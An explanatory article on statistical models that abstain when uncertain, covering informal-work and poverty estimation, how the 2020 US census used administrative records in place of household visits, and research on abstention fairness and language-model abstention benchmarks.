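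Estimates of the shadow economy measure output, so even a perfect one wouldn't give the number of informal workers. In a hypothetical country where 60% of workers are informal and each produces a third as much as a formal worker, informal workers account for only 33% of output. An official who read that as the share of workers who are informal would miss almost half of the informal workers.

### Predicting who is poor

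Aid agencies often need to find poor households in places where few people have payslips. They can ask a sample of households about everything they consume, then fit a model that predicts consumption from information that is cheaper to collect. This can be household traits, such as the roof, the number of rooms and whether the family owns a bicycle, or phone records, such as the number of calls and the size of top-ups. Satellite images can show that a neighbourhood looks poor, but they are less useful for choosing between two families in the same building.

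Togo used phone records during the COVID-19 pandemic for Novissi, an emergency programme that sent cash through mobile payments. Novissi began in and around the capital, Lomé, and the government then wanted to extend it to 100 of the poorest of the country's 397 cantons (small local districts). Researchers used past phone activity to predict each subscriber's consumption. According to *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, choosing recipients by these predictions substantially outperformed choosing them by where they lived.

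But the model's accuracy varied by region. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) suggests that differences in phone use and in the geography of poverty explain this, and adds that the model still made fewer targeting errors than the alternatives without machine learning. Those results support using the model in an emergency, but they don't show that a single cut-off treated people in every region alike. If even better-off people in one region seldom make calls, the model could rate too many of them as poor and divert money from poorer people elsewhere.

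Old records can cause a similar problem. A taxi driver who lost all his customers in a lockdown may still look financially comfortable in phone records from the month before. Newer records would help only if the model had also learned how people change their phone use when they lose income. People who share a phone or don't have one are even harder to assess, and an agency that relies only on phone records can't score someone who has no records.

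In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) tested how well phone records distinguish poor households from others in Afghanistan. They matched the records to survey data from a government programme for the "ultra-poor". If one ultra-poor household and one other household are picked at random, the phone model ranks the ultra-poor one as poorer 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Poverty Mapping* gives the equivalent figures as 73% for a measure of assets and 71% for consumption. Phone records were therefore nearly as good as a household survey, but none of the three measures separated the groups well. Combining phone and survey data worked better than either alone.

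Ranking households is easier than counting the poor. Suppose the logarithm of household consumption follows a bell curve and the poverty line is one standard deviation below the average, so 16% of households are poor. If a model explains 40% of the variation, its predictions cluster closer to the average than real consumption does, and only about 6% fall below the line. An agency that pays the lowest-ranked 16% can ignore this clustering, but one that counts predictions below the line will undercount the poor by almost two-thirds.

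Statisticians can correct this by adding random variation to each prediction, so that the predictions vary as much as real consumption. The count will then be right on average in the area where they fitted the model. If they use the model in another region where its predictions are too high by a quarter of a standard deviation, they will estimate a poverty rate of 11% when the true rate is 16%. The agency would need to measure consumption for some households in the new region to find the error.

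### Correcting a count for misclassification

A similar correction is possible when a model sorts people into informal workers and others. It requires two error rates. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of informal workers whom the model identifies. The false-flag rate, *f*, is the share of other people whom it wrongly labels informal. If the true share of informal workers is *p*, the model reports

*r* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

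Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In a hypothetical region, 10% of people are informal workers. The model correctly flags 60% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, so its estimate is 6% plus 1.8%, or 7.8%. Correcting for both error rates gives (7.8 − 2) / (60 − 2), or 10%.

Suppose the agency has never checked the model in this region and uses a sensitivity of 85% measured in another region. The corrected figure is then (7.8 − 2) / (85 − 2), or 7.0%. This is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure, but officials may trust it more because it has been corrected.

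A borrowed sensitivity causes a larger error where informal work is common. If 88% of people in the region were informal workers, the same model would classify 53% as informal, and correcting with the borrowed sensitivity would raise this only to 61%. Where informal work is rare, the false-flag rate matters more. In the original region, assuming a rate of 5% instead of 2% would reduce the corrected share from 10% to 5.1%, even with the right sensitivity.

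The ONS tests suggest that borrowing error rates is risky even within one country. The census model found 96.5% of sales and retail assistants in census answers, while the combined model found 89.3% of them in the coronavirus survey. For a broad group of administrative jobs, the figures were 86.2% and 76.3%. The tests used different models and question wording, but an agency that borrows an error rate would often face the same differences.

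Checking the model's sensitivity locally avoids borrowing an estimate from elsewhere, but the check has to be large enough. If interviewers find 50 informal workers in the invented region and the model has identified 30 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The corrected share could then be from about 8% to 13%. With 500 informal workers and the same estimated sensitivity, the range narrows to between 9.3% and 10.8%. Finding 500 informal workers would take a random sample of about 5,000 people if their true share is 10%.

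A correction that gives the right total can still mislead officials about particular groups. Suppose the region has equal numbers of men and women, 10% of each are informal workers, and the model finds 70% of these men but only 50% of these women, perhaps because more of the women work at home. Correcting both groups' figures with the average sensitivity of 60% gives estimates of 11.7% for men and 8.3% for women. The total is still 10%, but a ministry using these estimates would see a gap between men and women that doesn't exist, and might direct money for informal workers away from women.

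## How did the 2020 US census decide when records could replace a visit?

The US Census Bureau built abstention into its 2020 census. When a household had not returned its form and a first visit had failed, the Bureau used statistical models to estimate whether administrative records were good enough to replace an interview. If they were, it usually planned no more visits. If they weren't, the model abstained and the home went back to field staff, who could visit up to five more times. They could also interview a proxy, someone outside the household such as a neighbour or landlord.

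The 2020 census was the first US census to count households from records in this way, according to Mulry, Mule and colleagues (2023) in *Usage of Administrative Record Modeling in the United States 2020 U.S. Census*. The Bureau used records to settle the status of 6.97 million addresses, 4.6% of the total. It classified 4.86 million as occupied homes, 1.75 million as vacant homes and 0.36 million as not homes. The census relied on records far less than the separate simulation did, which was made entirely from them.

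Keller reports in *Administrative Record Use in the 2020 Census For Modeling and Processing* that records supplied the final answer for 13.6% of addresses that needed follow-up. The models classified records as good enough to use for a larger share of these addresses, but some of those households gave an interview at the first visit.

### Building a list of residents

For each address, the Bureau made a roster of the people listed there in recent records. It used tax returns, forms reporting income to the tax authority, Medicare enrolment, Indian Health Service patient files, and a file that links children to their parents. Normally, at least one person had to appear at the address in two sources from different agencies.

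A person could appear on a roster only if they had one of the Bureau's anonymous identification keys and their address was on the master list. If nobody in a home had a key, there was no roster, so the Bureau could not count the residents from records. A household where only some residents had keys was riskier, because its roster might look complete when it wasn't. If one resident had a key and two relatives did not, the roster would list only one person.

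Tax households also differ from census households. The National Academies point out that a tax return can leave out adults who share the home but are not the filer's dependants. The Bureau linked children to every address where either parent appeared, so a child of separated parents could be on two rosters.

### Is anyone living there?

The housing-status model estimated the probability that each address was an occupied home, a vacant home or not a home. It used multinomial logistic regression, which calculates a score *s* for each status from the predictors and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

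*p*<sub>k</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>k</sub>) / (exp(*s*<sub>occupied</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>vacant</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>not a home</sub>)).

The model relied heavily on the codes that mail carriers assign to letters they can't deliver, such as "vacant" or "no such number". Some of the other predictors described the records found for the address, and others described the neighbourhood, including the shares of residents who were Black, Hispanic or poor, or who spoke a language other than English at home.

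Choosing the most probable status was not accurate enough in a 2016 test, according to Fay (2021), in *Review of Research Supporting the Use of Administrative Record Enumeration*. The Bureau instead measured how far each address was from an ideal case. For a vacant home, the ideal is a vacancy probability of 1 and an occupancy probability of 0, so the distance is

*d*<sub>vacant</sub> = √((1 − *p*<sub>vacant</sub>)² + *p*<sub>occupied</sub>²).

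Suppose two addresses each have a 0.7 probability of being vacant. The first has a 0.3 probability of being occupied, which gives a distance of 0.42. The second has a 0.3 probability of not being a home and no chance of being occupied, which gives a distance of 0.30. A hypothetical cut-off of 0.35 would accept only the second as vacant. This makes sense for a population count, because recording an occupied home as vacant leaves people out, while recording a shop as a vacant home doesn't.

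### Who lives there?

If a home appeared to be occupied, the Bureau needed to know whether its roster for that home was right. For each person on the roster, the person-place model estimated the probability that continued fieldwork would have counted that person at that address. Its predictors included which sources listed the person there and whether they also listed the person somewhere else.

The household then received the lowest probability of anyone on its roster. If four people had probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, their household got 0.6, although their average was 0.85.

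The Bureau considered using the minimum a conservative choice. It is stricter than an average, but 0.6 is the highest possible chance that all four people live there, because that chance can't exceed the least certain person's. If each person's chance were independent of the others', it would be only 0.49. The difference grows with household size. Six people with probabilities of 0.9 would get a household value of 0.9, but under independence the chance that all six live there is 0.53. Families often move together, so the true chance may be closer to the minimum than independence implies.

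The person-place model also gives no probability for a resident who isn't on the roster. If a lodger is missing from the records, every listed person can still have a high probability.

The household-composition model provided some protection against this. It estimated the probability of each of eight outcomes for an address: vacant; one, two or three adults, each with or without children; and four or more adults. The Bureau then took the probability of the outcome that matched the roster. If a roster listed one adult but the 2010 census had usually found two adults at similar addresses, that probability would be low and the home might go back to field staff.

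These types are broad, however. Two adults with one child are the same type as two adults with four children, so a roster could omit three children and still have the right type.

The Bureau left households of seven or more people out of the modelling because the 2010 data had too few of them for reliable estimates. That is a sensible reason not to use the model when the records list seven people. But if eight people live in a home and the records list only four, the model would treat it as a household of four.

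### Turning two probabilities into a decision

The Bureau combined the results of the person-place and household-composition models in one score. The ideal point is (1, 1), where both probabilities are 1, and the score is the distance from it:

*d*<sub>occupied</sub> = √((1 − *p*<sub>person-place</sub>)² + (1 − *p*<sub>composition</sub>)²).

For a home with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the distance is √(0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.22. For one with 0.6 and 0.5, it is √(0.16 + 0.25), or about 0.64. With a cut-off of 0.4, invented for this example, records could replace further visits at the first home, but field staff would still have to follow up on the second.

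The real cut-off may have been much looser. In a simulation with 2010 data, Keller's *Analyzing Tradeoff Between Administrative Records Enumeration and Count Imputation* set the cut-off for the best records at 0.685 for occupied homes and 0.330 for vacant ones. Both occupied homes above would have passed, and so would a home with two probabilities of 0.52. In 2021, Fay listed the cut-offs used in the census among the technical details the Bureau could still clarify. Without those cut-offs, outsiders can't tell how strict the rule was.

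The distance also doesn't translate directly into a risk of error. Probabilities of 1 and 0.5 give a distance of 0.5, and two probabilities of 0.65 give almost the same distance, but the records in the two cases could be wrong for different reasons and at different rates. The National Academies suggest testing alternatives, including a cut-off based on the probability of error.

The Bureau chose this distance method because it was simpler than an earlier approach and applied the same standard everywhere. The earlier approach chose homes by optimising across a whole area. *A Distance Metric for Modeling the Quality of Administrative Records* (Keller, Mule and colleagues, 2018) compared the two, and Fay calls the results essentially a tie.

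### How the rule worked in the field

Fieldwork had several safeguards that the formulas don't show.

1. Every home in follow-up got at least one visit, however good its records were.
2. If a home had high-quality records and the first visit produced no interview, the Bureau generally planned no second visit. For homes it had classified as occupied, it didn't seek a proxy interview either.
3. If the models classified an address as vacant or not a home, the Bureau sent it another letter. Unless the letter came back as undeliverable, the address returned to the fieldwork list.
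4. A census form or interview took priority over the records, even if it arrived later.

The Bureau generally updated the classifications every month as new records arrived, so a home left unclassified at first could be classified later in the count.

Near the end of fieldwork, the Bureau applied a looser standard to homes that were still unresolved. The pandemic had delayed visits and the delivery of tax records. In September 2020, the tax authority allowed the Bureau to use some uncorroborated records to determine household size. About 92% of the occupied homes counted from records met the original standard, and most of the others were counted under these late changes.

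Lowering the standard was reasonable at that point, because the main alternative was to impute a home's status and number of residents from similar addresses. In Keller's simulation, the most promising cut-offs used records for about 10% to 20% of unresolved addresses and imputation for the rest. When a model should abstain therefore depends on what will replace its answer.

### How often did records match interviews?

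Good records were scarcer for homes in follow-up, where the Bureau needed them most. According to the National Academies, high-quality rosters existed for 43% of all addresses but only 23% of the follow-up homes where a household member gave an interview. The 43% is a share of all addresses, including vacant ones, so the gap would probably be wider if only occupied homes were counted.

*Comparisons of Administrative Record Rosters to Census Self-Responses* (2023) compared the rosters with census answers at addresses that had both. The follow-up column below covers interviews with household members, not proxies.

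| Household size | Returned a census form | Interviewed in follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Census and records agree | 79.5% | 58.7% |
| Census has one more person | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Census has one fewer person | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Difference of two or more | 3.8% | 12.8% |

Many of these differences cancel out in an area's total, but less so for some groups than for others. When the two sources differed by one person, the census had the larger number between 55% and 95% of the time, depending on characteristics such as race, ethnicity, age and family structure. For groups at the upper end, replacing interviews with records would lower the count by one in almost all of these cases.

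When records and an interview give different counts for a home, either or both may be wrong. Fay describes a 2015 test in Maricopa County, Arizona, in which specially trained workers returned to homes where the two counts differed. Of 797 homes where a household member had answered the first interview, the new count matched the interview in 468, the records in 147 and neither in 182. Where a proxy had answered, the new count matched the proxy's in 105 homes and the records in 102.

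That test suggests that records were about as good as a neighbour's account but worse than an answer from someone in the home. The test used an earlier version of the method, which lacked the required visit and other safeguards added later, so it probably understates how well the 2020 rule worked.

The difficulty isn't unique to the United States. Statistics Canada's evaluations found that 61% of households built from records exactly matched the census.

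### Were record-based counts more accurate than proxies?

The post-enumeration survey gives a more favourable result for records. The National Academies report these figures for people counted in different ways:

| Source of the census answer | Correctly counted | Ethnicity missing | Race missing | Age or birth date missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household's own form | 97% | 2–3% | 2–3% | 1% |
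| Administrative records | 95% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Follow-up interview with a household member | 94% for the household head, 77% for another member | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| Proxy interview | 87% | 38% | 41% | 61% |

The 97% applies to forms that included the Bureau's identification code.

A person counts as correct here if the census was right to include them, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how many people the records missed. If five people live in a home and the roster correctly lists only two of them, its accuracy is 100%, even though three people are missing.

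The comparison with proxies also involves different sets of homes, because the Bureau used records where it had a promising roster, while many proxy interviews took place where it didn't. A fairer test would compare records with the answer that more visits would have produced at the same address. Some of those visits would have reached a resident, and others would have ended with a proxy interview. Among occupied follow-up homes that the Bureau didn't settle through records, proxies supplied about a third of the answers.

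Brown and Murray-Close also found a duplication rate of 9.0% among people with keys whom the Bureau had counted from records, compared with 2.1% among all people with keys in the census. This is compatible with the 95% figure, because one of a person's two entries can be correct. If the record-based entry were the wrong one half the time, duplicates would make 4.5% of these record-based entries wrong.

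Missing ethnicity data make the results harder to check by group. The Bureau statistically filled in ethnicity for more than a quarter of the people counted from records, so estimates of the Hispanic population depend partly on those filled-in answers.

Fay concluded that the published evidence couldn't show whether records had improved or reduced the quality of the census. The later results make it plausible that the records improved on proxies for the people they listed, but don't settle the question of people missing from the rosters.

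### When an occupied home looks vacant

The most damaging error is to classify an occupied home as vacant, because the census then misses everyone who lives there. No one has measured how often this happened. If, hypothetically, 2% of the 1.75 million homes that the Bureau classified as vacant from records had an average of 2.5 residents, the census would have missed about 87,000 people.

This error is most likely for people who are missing from the records. The housing-status model used the absence of records as evidence that an address was empty. That is usually reasonable, but an address can also lack records because the family living there files no tax return and receives no federal benefits.

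The extra letter and the visit provide some protection, but they may work less well for a rural home without mail delivery, where a letter can come back even though people live there. If the residents are also at work when the census worker arrives, both checks could fail.

Fay reports that the Bureau's modelling team found signs of this problem when it compared vacancy rates in areas with different shares of Hispanic and Black residents. The team worried that the models might classify too many homes as vacant in areas with a high share of non-Hispanic Black residents, so the Bureau added the extra letter. Fay found few studies, perhaps only one, of how counting from records affected groups that censuses have historically undercounted.

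Simulations with 2010 data show why the letter and visit mattered. Of the follow-up addresses that the models classified as vacant, the census had recorded about 80% as vacant, 10% as occupied and 10% as nonexistent. The simulations could not include the benefit of a visit, so the error rate in 2020 should have been lower.

Some of the apparent errors were also mistakes in the census itself, since census workers' answers aren't always correct. In another simulation that Fay describes, the 2010 census had counted 987,000 people in homes that the models would have classified as vacant. The coverage survey supported only about 698,000 of those entries, though that is still many residents whom the models could have missed.

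### What the census couldn't learn from unvisited homes

The Bureau trained the models on the 2010 census, in which field staff had tried to resolve every home that needed follow-up, so it could compare the 2010 records with the answers from fieldwork. By 2020, those data were ten years old. If people had changed how they shared homes or filed taxes, the relation between records and residents might have changed too.

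The models also learned to predict what the census would record. In a 2015 study that Fay reviews, Brown, Childs and O'Hara looked at homes where a model gave the records a 90% chance of matching the census count. The independent coverage survey agreed with the records in 96% of these homes when the census answer showed no sign of error, but in only 80% when it showed at least one warning sign, such as a proxy interview. The 90% estimate was therefore too high for the homes that were hardest to count.

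The 2020 rule created another problem for future models, because the Bureau stopped looking for a better answer when it accepted records after one failed visit. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines which cases have known answers.

Suppose 1,000 follow-up homes have high-quality rosters. Someone answers the door at 400 of them, and the roster matches the interview at 280 of those, or 70%. Nobody answers at the other 600, so the agency uses the rosters and makes no further visits. The match rate across all 1,000 homes could be anywhere from 28%, if all 600 of those rosters are wrong, to 88%, if they are all right, and the data can't narrow this range.

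An analyst could assume that the 600 rosters are also right 70% of the time. That would treat people who were out, or chose not to answer, as similar to people who came to the door. Using the final census file as the truth would be worse, because it contains the model's output for the 600 homes. Every roster would match itself, and the analyst would get 88%, the best possible result, without any new evidence.

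The published comparisons with interviews have the same limitation. They cover homes where residents answered, but the rule substituted records for visits at homes where residents hadn't answered.

For 2030, the National Academies recommend continuing to visit at least a sample of homes that records could resolve, or doing so in a large census test. These visits would provide recent training data and reveal the rule's errors.

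### The reduced 2026 test

The Bureau planned such work for its 2026 Census Test, the first of two major field tests before 2030. It would have tested the input data, accuracy and results of new models for counting some nonresponding households without a visit. The Bureau removed all three parts, according to GAO.

After a review by the Department of Commerce, the Bureau focused the test on using postal workers as census takers and on changes to field offices, staffing and training. It cut the sites from six to two, Huntsville in Alabama and Spartanburg in South Carolina, and reduced or removed 10 of 19 planned activities. The hiring goal fell from 1,247 people to 112.

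The Bureau kept its work on matching people across records but dropped a test of new methods for responses that arrive without an address identification code. Better matching could improve rosters, but it can't measure how often the finished rosters are right.

The revised test used the American Community Survey's online questionnaire, which takes about 40 minutes to complete, compared with 10 minutes for the 2020 census form. Officials said they chose it partly because it already had government approval. The questionnaire was only in English and asked about citizenship. Because response to such a form can differ from that to a census, the Bureau said it wouldn't use the results to predict response rates.

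In a 2019 test, adding a citizenship question had no significant effect on the overall response rate, but it reduced response in mostly Hispanic areas and areas due to receive bilingual materials. Research in 2025 found a similar effect for households with at least one noncitizen. If the question had the same effect in 2030, more of these households would need follow-up, and good rosters are less common among households in follow-up.

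GAO recommended that the Bureau test the removed features before finalising the census design. The Department of Commerce agreed, and the Bureau has said it will continue small-scale tests through 2029. The second major field test, a dress rehearsal in 2028, will mainly refine systems that the Bureau has already chosen, so that would be late to discover that the models work poorly for a particular group.

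Staffing could make the work harder. The Bureau lost 16% of its staff between January and October 2025, and its largest skills gaps include data science and machine learning.

### Plans for 2030

The Bureau still expects to use records more widely in 2030. According to *Counting on Administrative Records*, an article from the population research organisation PRB, the Bureau plans to use them to identify residential addresses, match online responses to addresses and count households that don't respond. It is also developing a file organised around people instead of homes, built from several sets of records.

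The National Academies consider it challenging but feasible to raise the share of addresses resolved by records from about 5% to 10%. Ten percent of addresses would be about a quarter of the follow-up workload. They think it is too early to count a large part of the population from records without first trying to contact those people.

Reaching 10% would require better records or a looser cut-off. Better records could raise the answer rate without reducing accuracy, but a looser cut-off would add homes where the models' predictions are less certain. The Bureau would need results by group to see whether the extra errors fell mainly on people the census already undercounts.

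Records could also become less complete. PRB notes that recent immigrants are limiting their contact with government agencies, which reduces both census response and the number of records about them. More states are passing laws against sharing personal data with the federal government. A cut-off chosen with older records could let records replace too many visits if people are missing from newer files but the remaining entries still look consistent.

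PRB warns that detailed plans for using records may not appear until 2029, a year before the 2030 census. The Census Bureau has also disbanded the advisory committees that let outside experts comment on its methods.

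## How can one test whether a model abstains in the right cases?

The models in the 2020 US census abstained when a household's records looked too weak to replace a visit. To test such a rule, an agency has to check both the homes where the model answered and the homes it referred to a person. Wrong answers suggest that the model should have abstained more often. If it would have been right about most of the homes it referred, the agency is paying for visits it doesn't need. A rule that works well for ordinary homes can still work badly for unusual ones.

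### Answer rate and error among answers

Two measures describe how well a confidence threshold works:

*answer rate* = *answered cases* / *all cases*

*error among answers* = *wrong answers* / *answered cases*.

A higher threshold lowers the answer rate and usually lowers the error too. Machine learning researchers call the plot of error against answer rate the risk-coverage curve. The table shows three points on such a curve for an invented city with 9,000 ordinary homes and 1,000 unusual ones, such as converted garages.

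| Threshold | Ordinary homes answered | Error | Unusual homes answered | Error | All homes answered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 4.7% | 1,000 | 41% | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| Medium | 8,100 | 3% | 300 | 20% | 8,400 | 3.6% |
| Strict | 6,300 | 2% | 100 | 25% | 6,400 | 2.4% |

Moving from the medium threshold to the strict one raises the error among unusual homes from 20% to 25%, because the 200 answers the model withholds are more accurate on average than the 100 it keeps. But an official who saw only the last two columns would probably think the strict threshold was the most accurate.

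Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. This makes methods easy to compare, but it can hide a group for which error rises as the model abstains more.

### Why abstention can widen the gap between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this problem in real models when they tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading cue works for most cases. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and then fail on patients who have fluid but no tube. Those patients matter most because some of them have not been diagnosed yet.

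Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. That group's accuracy fell on a dataset of celebrity photographs, and on three other datasets it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half of the cases instead of all of them. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

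Jones and colleagues chose datasets where earlier research had found misleading cues, so their results show that abstention can widen gaps but not how often it does. But counting models use similar cues. For example, they take a lack of tax records as a sign that a home is empty.

Abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between groups, or even lower a group's accuracy, when a model makes confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the model withholds every answer whose margin is between −1 and 1. If the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this threshold raises accuracy from 80% to 93% in one group and from 60% to 68% in another, so the gap grows from 20 points to 25. In a group that starts at 40%, accuracy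 falls to 32%, because more of the confident answers are wrong than right. The researchers prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, raising the threshold increases accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and reduces it in a group that starts below 50%.

They also propose a useful benchmark, which has the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real model but draws them at random from all the right and wrong answers the model would give if it never abstained. At the strict threshold in the invented city, the benchmark's error rate among unusual homes is 16%, compared with the model's 25%. All five real models did substantially worse than this benchmark on their worst-off group.

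The researchers then trained new models to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst. These models had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention. Abstaining more improved accuracy on the worst-off groups at close to the benchmark rate, with small gaps left on two datasets. The method requires a group label for each training case. An agency could use it for converted garages if it had enough of them with known answers, but not for a kind of home missing from its training data.

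### Uneven answer rates

At the medium threshold in the invented city, the model answers only 30% of unusual homes, compared with 67% for the benchmark, so most of the group depends on visits under the model. The model would look fair if judged only by its error among unusual homes, which is 20%, compared with 22% for the benchmark. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be least certain about under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities.

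Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured this unevenness in three image models. They chose thresholds meant to give an 80% answer rate, then subtracted the lowest group's answer rate from the overall rate. In the invented city, that gap would be 84% minus 30%, or 54 points. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, the gap was 13 to 22 points when they measured confidence by the difference between a model's two highest scores. Using only the highest score reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error by about 2 points.

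The same change raised the error of the worst-off group by 5 to 7 points on a second set of images. An agency therefore can't assume that a confidence measure that was fair elsewhere will be fair on its own images.

Sahoo and colleagues also compare each measure with one that mixes random noise into the confidence. Noise makes answer rates more equal across groups, because with enough of it the model abstains at random. Equal answer rates are therefore only worth having if the method does better than noise. If the invented city referred 16% of its homes at random, both groups would have an answer rate of 84%, but the error among answers for unusual homes would be 41%.

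Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group, as with the languages described earlier. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) recommends this for methods that return a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one. On one Waterbirds test, separate thresholds increased the average size of the worst-off group's sets from 1.08 answers to 1.28. For a census office, the equivalent would be wider ranges or more visits.

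Separate thresholds also depend on how the agency defines its groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check fairness for broad groups but not for the smaller groups within them. A threshold that works for rural homes as a whole could still fail for cottages that share an address with the house in front.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, look for a better basis for abstaining when new cases differ from the training data. They use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the model's answer is right and that it is wrong. The best score for deciding whether to answer case *x* is then

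*s(x)* = *p*<sub>right</sub>*(x)* / *p*<sub>wrong</sub>*(x)*,

where *p*<sub>right</sub>*(x)* is how common cases like *x* are among those the model gets right, and *p*<sub>wrong</sub>*(x)* is the same for those it gets wrong. For any given share of right answers that the agency is willing to withhold, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones.

Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it. One of their methods compares a case's distance from the nearest training cases the model got right with its distance from the nearest ones the model got wrong. They combine this with the difference between the model's two highest scores. On photographs mixed with altered versions such as sketches, the combination reduced the average area under the error curve to 0.050, from 0.084 with ordinary confidence. Most of the gain came from the score difference, which gave 0.057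 by itself. On product reviews that differed from the training data, their best method reduced the area only from 0.139 to 0.136.

These are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show whether the method helped the groups that the models handled worst. The distance score could also cause problems for counting because it depends on the ratio of the two distances. A home at distances of 1 and 1.1 gets the same score as one at distances of 10 and 11, so the model would be just as likely to answer for the second home, even though it is unlike anything in the training data. An agency using the method should also set a limit on how far a home can be from every known case.

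### Testing language models

Agencies that use language models to code jobs or read addresses can draw on a separate set of tests called *AbstentionBench*. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer, along with others that it should answer. Some of the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, shows whether it abstains too often.

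The researchers tested 20 models. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. Their reasoning sometimes included expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer. The 20 models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones, so the scores are out of date.

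The method is still useful. The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting necessary information from ordinary mathematics and science problems. A census office could similarly remove the list of residents from household files with known answers and check whether the model still gives a number. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist and reports that their behaviour on these reliably predicts how they handle rare real ones. An office could therefore use invented job titles as an easy first test of an occupation coder.

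Tests like these sort questions into answerable and unanswerable, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out about AbstentionBench. Most census cases fall between the two, because the records support a guess that may be wrong. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also scores the clarification that a model gives after abstaining. This would suit fieldwork, because an interviewer who knows that the records list two different families is better prepared than one who knows only that the model abstained.

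### A scoring rule for uncertain answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that common tests encourage guessing because they give abstaining the same score as a wrong answer. They propose telling the model how the test will score it. One version gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is

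*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each one still scored below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered. At a penalty of 1, asking each model twice and abstaining when the two answers disagreed improved every model's score. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

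Applying the rule to the invented city shows why agencies should calculate scores by group. At the medium threshold and a penalty of 9, the model earns 7,857 points for correct answers on ordinary homes and loses 2,187 for wrong ones. On unusual homes, it earns 240 and loses 540. The city's total is 5,370 points, but the model would have scored higher on unusual homes by always abstaining.

An agency that can't settle on one threshold can average the score over many. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this average for models that state a confidence with each answer. If all thresholds are weighted equally, the average score rewards correct answers and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model then gets its best expected score by stating its true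 chance of being right.

Telling a model about the penalty doesn't guarantee that it will respond sensibly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, which reacted much more to the prompt's wording than to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

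Larger models may do better, as the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a training method that gives finer control. But an agency shouldn't treat a high abstention rate as evidence of caution. It should vary the threshold and check that, as the threshold rises, the model answers fewer cases and gets a larger share of them right.

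Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, by converting the model's self-assessment into a probability and accepting only answers above the threshold. When Moon fitted the conversion on trivia questions and applied it to a second set of questions, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than never answering. Fitting it on the second set and applying it to the trivia questions made the model too cautious. A census office could have similar problems if it sets its threshold using ordinary homes and applies it to unusual ones.

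### From answers to the final count

The error among answers does not cover the homes that the model refers. At the medium threshold, the invented city has to visit 900 ordinary homes and 700 unusual ones. Suppose visits fail to produce the right number of residents at 5% of the ordinary homes and 30% of the unusual ones.

| | Ordinary homes | Unusual homes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the model | 243 | 60 |
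| Failed visits | 45 | 210 |
| Total wrong | 288 | 270 |
| Share of all homes in the group | 3.2% | 27% |

The error rate among the model's answers was 3.6%, but the final error rate is 5.6% across the city and 27% for unusual homes. More than three-quarters of the errors for unusual homes come from failed visits, so better interviewers would help more than a better model. If the city halved the rate of failed visits to these homes to 15%, perhaps by sending people who speak the residents' language, their final error rate would fall to 16.5%.

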